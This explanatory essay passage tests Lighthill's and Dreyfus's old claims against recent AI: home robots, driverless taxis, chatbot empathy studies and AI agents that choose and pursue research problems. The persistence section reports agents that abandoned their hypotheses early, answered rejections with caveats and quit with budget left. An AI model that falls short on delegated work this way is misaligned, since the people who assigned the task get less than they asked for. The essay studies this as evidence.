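In April 2025 the American company Physical Intelligence showed robots that tidied kitchens and bedrooms in houses that were not in their training data, though not reliably. The robots ran π0.5, a single neural network that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. The company's next model, π0.6, folded laundry, and according to Stanford HAI this kind of model works on different robots without separate training for each task. Nvidia and Google have built similar models. The Norwegian company 1X offered a household robot for about $20,000, with delivery in 2026, and said that its staff could remotely steer the robot through chores it had not learned. The companies' demonstrations show only what their robots can do at their best, and judging their reliability will require independent counts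 of failures in ordinary homes over time.

The Figure robot loaded about 72 parts an hour (90,000 in a little over 1,250 hours). This was useful work, but the robot did only one job at one place on the line, and the factory could arrange everything to suit it.

### Driverless cars

AI was nowhere near ready to drive in traffic when McCarthy answered Lighthill. By late 2025, Waymo had about 2,500 driverless taxis, each making about 26 trips a day. Apollo Go, run by the Chinese company Baidu, provided 1.5 million trips in 2022 and had grown since. Stanford HAI calls the early safety record promising. They work mostly where the weather is good, and people can remotely help a car that gets stuck, so the taxis cannot yet drive anywhere at any time. But the public relies on them in ordinary traffic, so the task counts as done in those places.

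Driving was one of Dreyfus's examples of a bodily skill. Driverless taxis run by digital computers now have much of that skill, though they feel no hunger or fear and have no stake in arriving. Robots have also made progress at ping-pong, another of his examples. In 2024 Google DeepMind tested a table tennis robot against 29 people it had not played before. The robot beat all the beginners and a little over half the intermediate players, but lost to all the advanced ones.

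### Whether the lag is a matter of principle

Robots still fail at housework, as Dreyfus would have expected, but a shortage of data could also explain the failure. Stanford HAI calls data the biggest constraint on robots, because each example needs either a robot doing the task or a detailed simulation, and both are slow and expensive. The Chinese company AgiBot has about 100 robots that people steer remotely for up to 17 hours a day to record examples. At that rate it would collect about 620,000 hours a year. Reading aloud the roughly 10 trillion tokens of good text on the internet would take more than 800 million hours, which is as much as AgiBot would record in over 1,300 years. The comparison is only a rough guide to the gap, because an hour of video and movement holds different information from an hour of speech.

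Driving fits the data explanation. Companies could record millions of miles from cars that people were driving anyway, but nobody has a large record of what hands feel as they work. A car also has few controls and mostly has to avoid touching things, while a hand has many joints and has to touch things constantly.

If a lack of data is the problem, robots should do steadily better in unfamiliar homes as they train on more homes, whereas if Dreyfus was right, they should improve at what they have practised but keep failing in new places. Physical Intelligence reported that π0.5 did better in new homes as the number of homes in its training data rose to about 100. That favours the data explanation, but it is one company's test of its own system on a few simple chores, and the improvement could level off well below what people can do.

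Lighthill reported a forecast that there was "negligible hope" of robots approaching human skill with hand and eye. The forecast held until 2000, and no robot has general human dexterity today. But it looks weaker every year as a claim about what machines can ever do, because robots have improved quickly at short tasks, at least in simulation.

Sutherland's more modest claim, that researchers would overlook problems until their machines acted in the world, has held up best. Stanford HAI finds that the hardest benchmarks for AI are the ones that require action in the real world, and models still have trouble with tasks such as cleaning a kitchen, even when they can describe the kitchen in detail.

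### Recognising feelings and responding to them

Testing machines against what Lighthill wrote about dealing with people requires distinguishing between recognising an emotion, responding well to it, and having it.

Language models do well on written tests of emotional intelligence. In 2025 the psychologist Katja Schlegel, of the University of Bern, and two colleagues gave six language models five standard tests. Each multiple-choice question describes a situation and asks, for instance, what somebody probably feels or how best to calm a colleague. The models averaged 81 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for people in the studies that first validated the tests. ChatGPT then wrote new questions for each test, and 467 people who took the old and new versions found them about equally difficult.

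Choosing the right answer from a list is easier than noticing during a conversation that something is wrong. The questions also describe in words what a person would otherwise have to pick up from a face or a tone of voice. Some of the tests are old enough that the models' training data may have included material about them. The result shows that the models contain a great deal of knowledge about emotions, as one would expect from training on novels, letters and advice columns.

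People often like the replies too. In 2023 researchers led by John Ayers at the University of California San Diego took 195 medical questions that doctors had answered on a public internet forum, and had health professionals compare the doctors' answers with ChatGPT's without knowing which was which. They preferred ChatGPT's in 79 per cent of the comparisons, and rated 45 per cent of its answers empathetic or very empathetic, against 5 per cent of the doctors'. The doctors were busy volunteers who wrote about a quarter as much, so this was an easy comparison for ChatGPT. In January 2025 Dariya Ovsyannikova and colleagues at the University of Toronto published a harder test. In four experiments with 556 people, readers rated AI replies to personal stories as more compassionate than those of selected people, including trained crisis-line workers. The result held when the readers knew which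 replies came from AI.

In nine experiments with more than 6,000 people, published in 2025, Matan Rubin and colleagues at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem found that people still rated AI-written replies as more empathetic and supportive when they were led to believe that a person had written them. Those who wanted emotional support also tended to choose a person over a machine, even if they had to wait. These results bear directly on Lighthill's claim. A machine can write a reply that comforts people, but part of the comfort comes from believing that somebody cares, and people lose that part when they know a machine wrote the reply.

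Ratings by onlookers are weak evidence of whether people are better off. The best trial so far tested Therabot, a chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College in the United States built for mental health treatment. They randomly assigned 210 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety, or at risk of an eating disorder, to use it for four weeks or to wait. Users with depression reported an average fall in symptoms of 51 per cent, and those with anxiety 31 per cent. Both groups improved more than the people who waited. But the researchers watched the conversations and could step in. They also did not compare Therabot with a human therapist, and almost any attention may help more than a waiting list.

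By contrast, in a trial by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, nearly 1,000 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it most were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable by the end. The researchers did not control how much each person used it, so lonely people may have used it more.

None of these studies provides evidence on whether the models feel anything. A model trained on human writing will produce sentences about feelings whether or not it has any, and its makers can train it to claim or deny them, so its own statements are almost useless as evidence. There is no agreed test to use instead. But Lighthill's claim was about what a machine without feelings could achieve. If today's models have no feelings, he was wrong to think that such machines could not respond usefully to people's feelings. If the models do have some, they can't be used to test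 his claim.

### Machines that choose research problems

The modest version of Lighthill's claim about goals, that machines depend on people to choose their problems, was still largely true at the leading companies in late 2026. OpenAI wrote in *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. It also sorted its researchers' use of AI agents by kind of work and found that high-level planning made up a tiny part of what the agents wrote.

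Agents were meanwhile taking over more of the rest. A second post of the same name, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) of 18 November, estimates that the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents completed rose from 23 to 46 per cent between March and October. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026) reports that pre-training researchers credited people with every central idea for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra in November, some of them described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and one credited it with key insights. These are OpenAI's accounts of its own product, and the company benefits both from impressive agents and from reassurance that people are in charge.

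Several studies from autumn 2026 come close to testing the strong version of the claim, that a machine could never tell a good problem from a poor one.

The largest study is *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026). They gave agents running on six language models the literature on four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025, collected more than 90,000 research proposals, and compared these with the papers that researchers published between January and August 2026. Because scientists don't all choose the same problems, they judged the proposals against how closely the 2026 papers matched one another. In machine learning systems, for example, the papers scored 13.56 per cent against each other, and one set of proposals from Meta's Llama 4 Scout scored 5.95 per cent. On average the agents reached 18 per cent of the human level for ideas and 26 per cent for the literature they cited.

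Matching what researchers did is an odd measure of good judgement, because researchers follow fashions and a machine might see something they had missed. Zhong and colleagues therefore had experts compare the agents' proposals with human papers without knowing which were which. The experts judged the proposals that resembled no human paper worst, so the agents had mostly not found neglected opportunities. The agents were also weaker at turning a direction into an approach that experts expected to work than at finding the direction.

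Other judges reached a similar verdict. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026), a scientist rated 24 proposals that agents had made in the area of his or her own paper and gave 18 of them 1 or 2 out of 5, for dwelling on minor details. That is only one person's opinion, and the proposals were rivals to that person's own work. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* describes a 12-week project in which people chose broad themes and agents chose the hypotheses for 936 studies. The project team found that 89 per cent of comparable human papers introduced a new method, concept or problem, against 20 per cent of the agents' studies. The gap was much narrower when two AI judges marked 202 of the studies. According to the Russian article *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом*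 (2026), the agents averaged 7.05 out of 10 for novelty and people 7.45, while for rigour the agents averaged 9.02 and people 7.00. I would not rely on AI judges for novelty, which is the very thing in question, but checking whether an experiment was careful does not take much taste.

In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) had six models propose experiments that followed from seven recent papers on language processing. Of 415 proposals, the judges found 194 sound, valuable and new, and 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way. The models' own top choices matched the judges' favourites more often than random picks would have, but Kanke could not show that these choices were better than always taking the first experiment the model wrote down. The judges were again models, so this is weak evidence of good taste. The models' judgement may be poor, but together with the human ratings,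 these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that such systems have *no* way of seeing which problems are right.

### Persistence

Lighthill also thought that people achieve things because feelings drive them. In July, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment, reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, that bears more on this claim than on the choice of problems, since people supplied the questions. They gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and separate money for computing. The researchers who wrote the original papers then marked the results as conference reviewers would, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

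The two agents did all the engineering without trouble and began with much the same hypotheses as the human authors, but then abandoned those hypotheses. One had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. Both dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours, based on small, weak experiments. When AI reviewers kept rejecting the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats. They finished with time left and more than half of their model budget unspent, whereas a determined doctoral student with the same money would have started again.

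The agents may have stopped early for reasons unrelated to feelings, though their behavior looks very like intellect without drive. They had no experience of how long six days is, and their makers had trained them mostly on tasks with a clear finish. The evidence is also thin, because there were only two papers, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them and had themselves answered the same questions in their own way. A second run of one question, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different tools, failed in nearly all the same ways, which makes it less likely that the first model was simply a bad choice.

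There have also been successes, though so far they are modest. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) reports that The AI Scientist, a system that produces its own ideas, experiments and papers, had a paper pass the first round of review at a workshop of a major conference. The workshop accepted 70 per cent of submissions, and Kirgis and colleagues note that the system's developers had entered three papers. At that rate, three ordinary submissions would have a 97 per cent chance of at least one passing. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), the agents chose their own question and carried it through to a finished paper in all five runs. They tended towards subjects with plenty of open data and chose questions partly because they were feasible. People had not yet judged the papers.

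The machines' tendency to choose easy questions with a clear score may be the best clue to what is missing. Training rewards a model for answers that pass a check, but it has no comparable signal for asking important questions, partly because scientists may not know for years which ones matter. That would produce the weakness Lighthill described even if feelings play no part. Developers might also fix it without giving machines feelings, by training them on records of which past questions proved important. No experiment can yet show whether the weakness comes from the missing signal or from a lack of feelings, because nobody can build two systems that differ only in whether they feel. Opinion inside OpenAI is also unsettled. Researchers there complained that the agents lack taste. One still thought people had the better ideas but told the company that he or she had no confidence that this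 would last.
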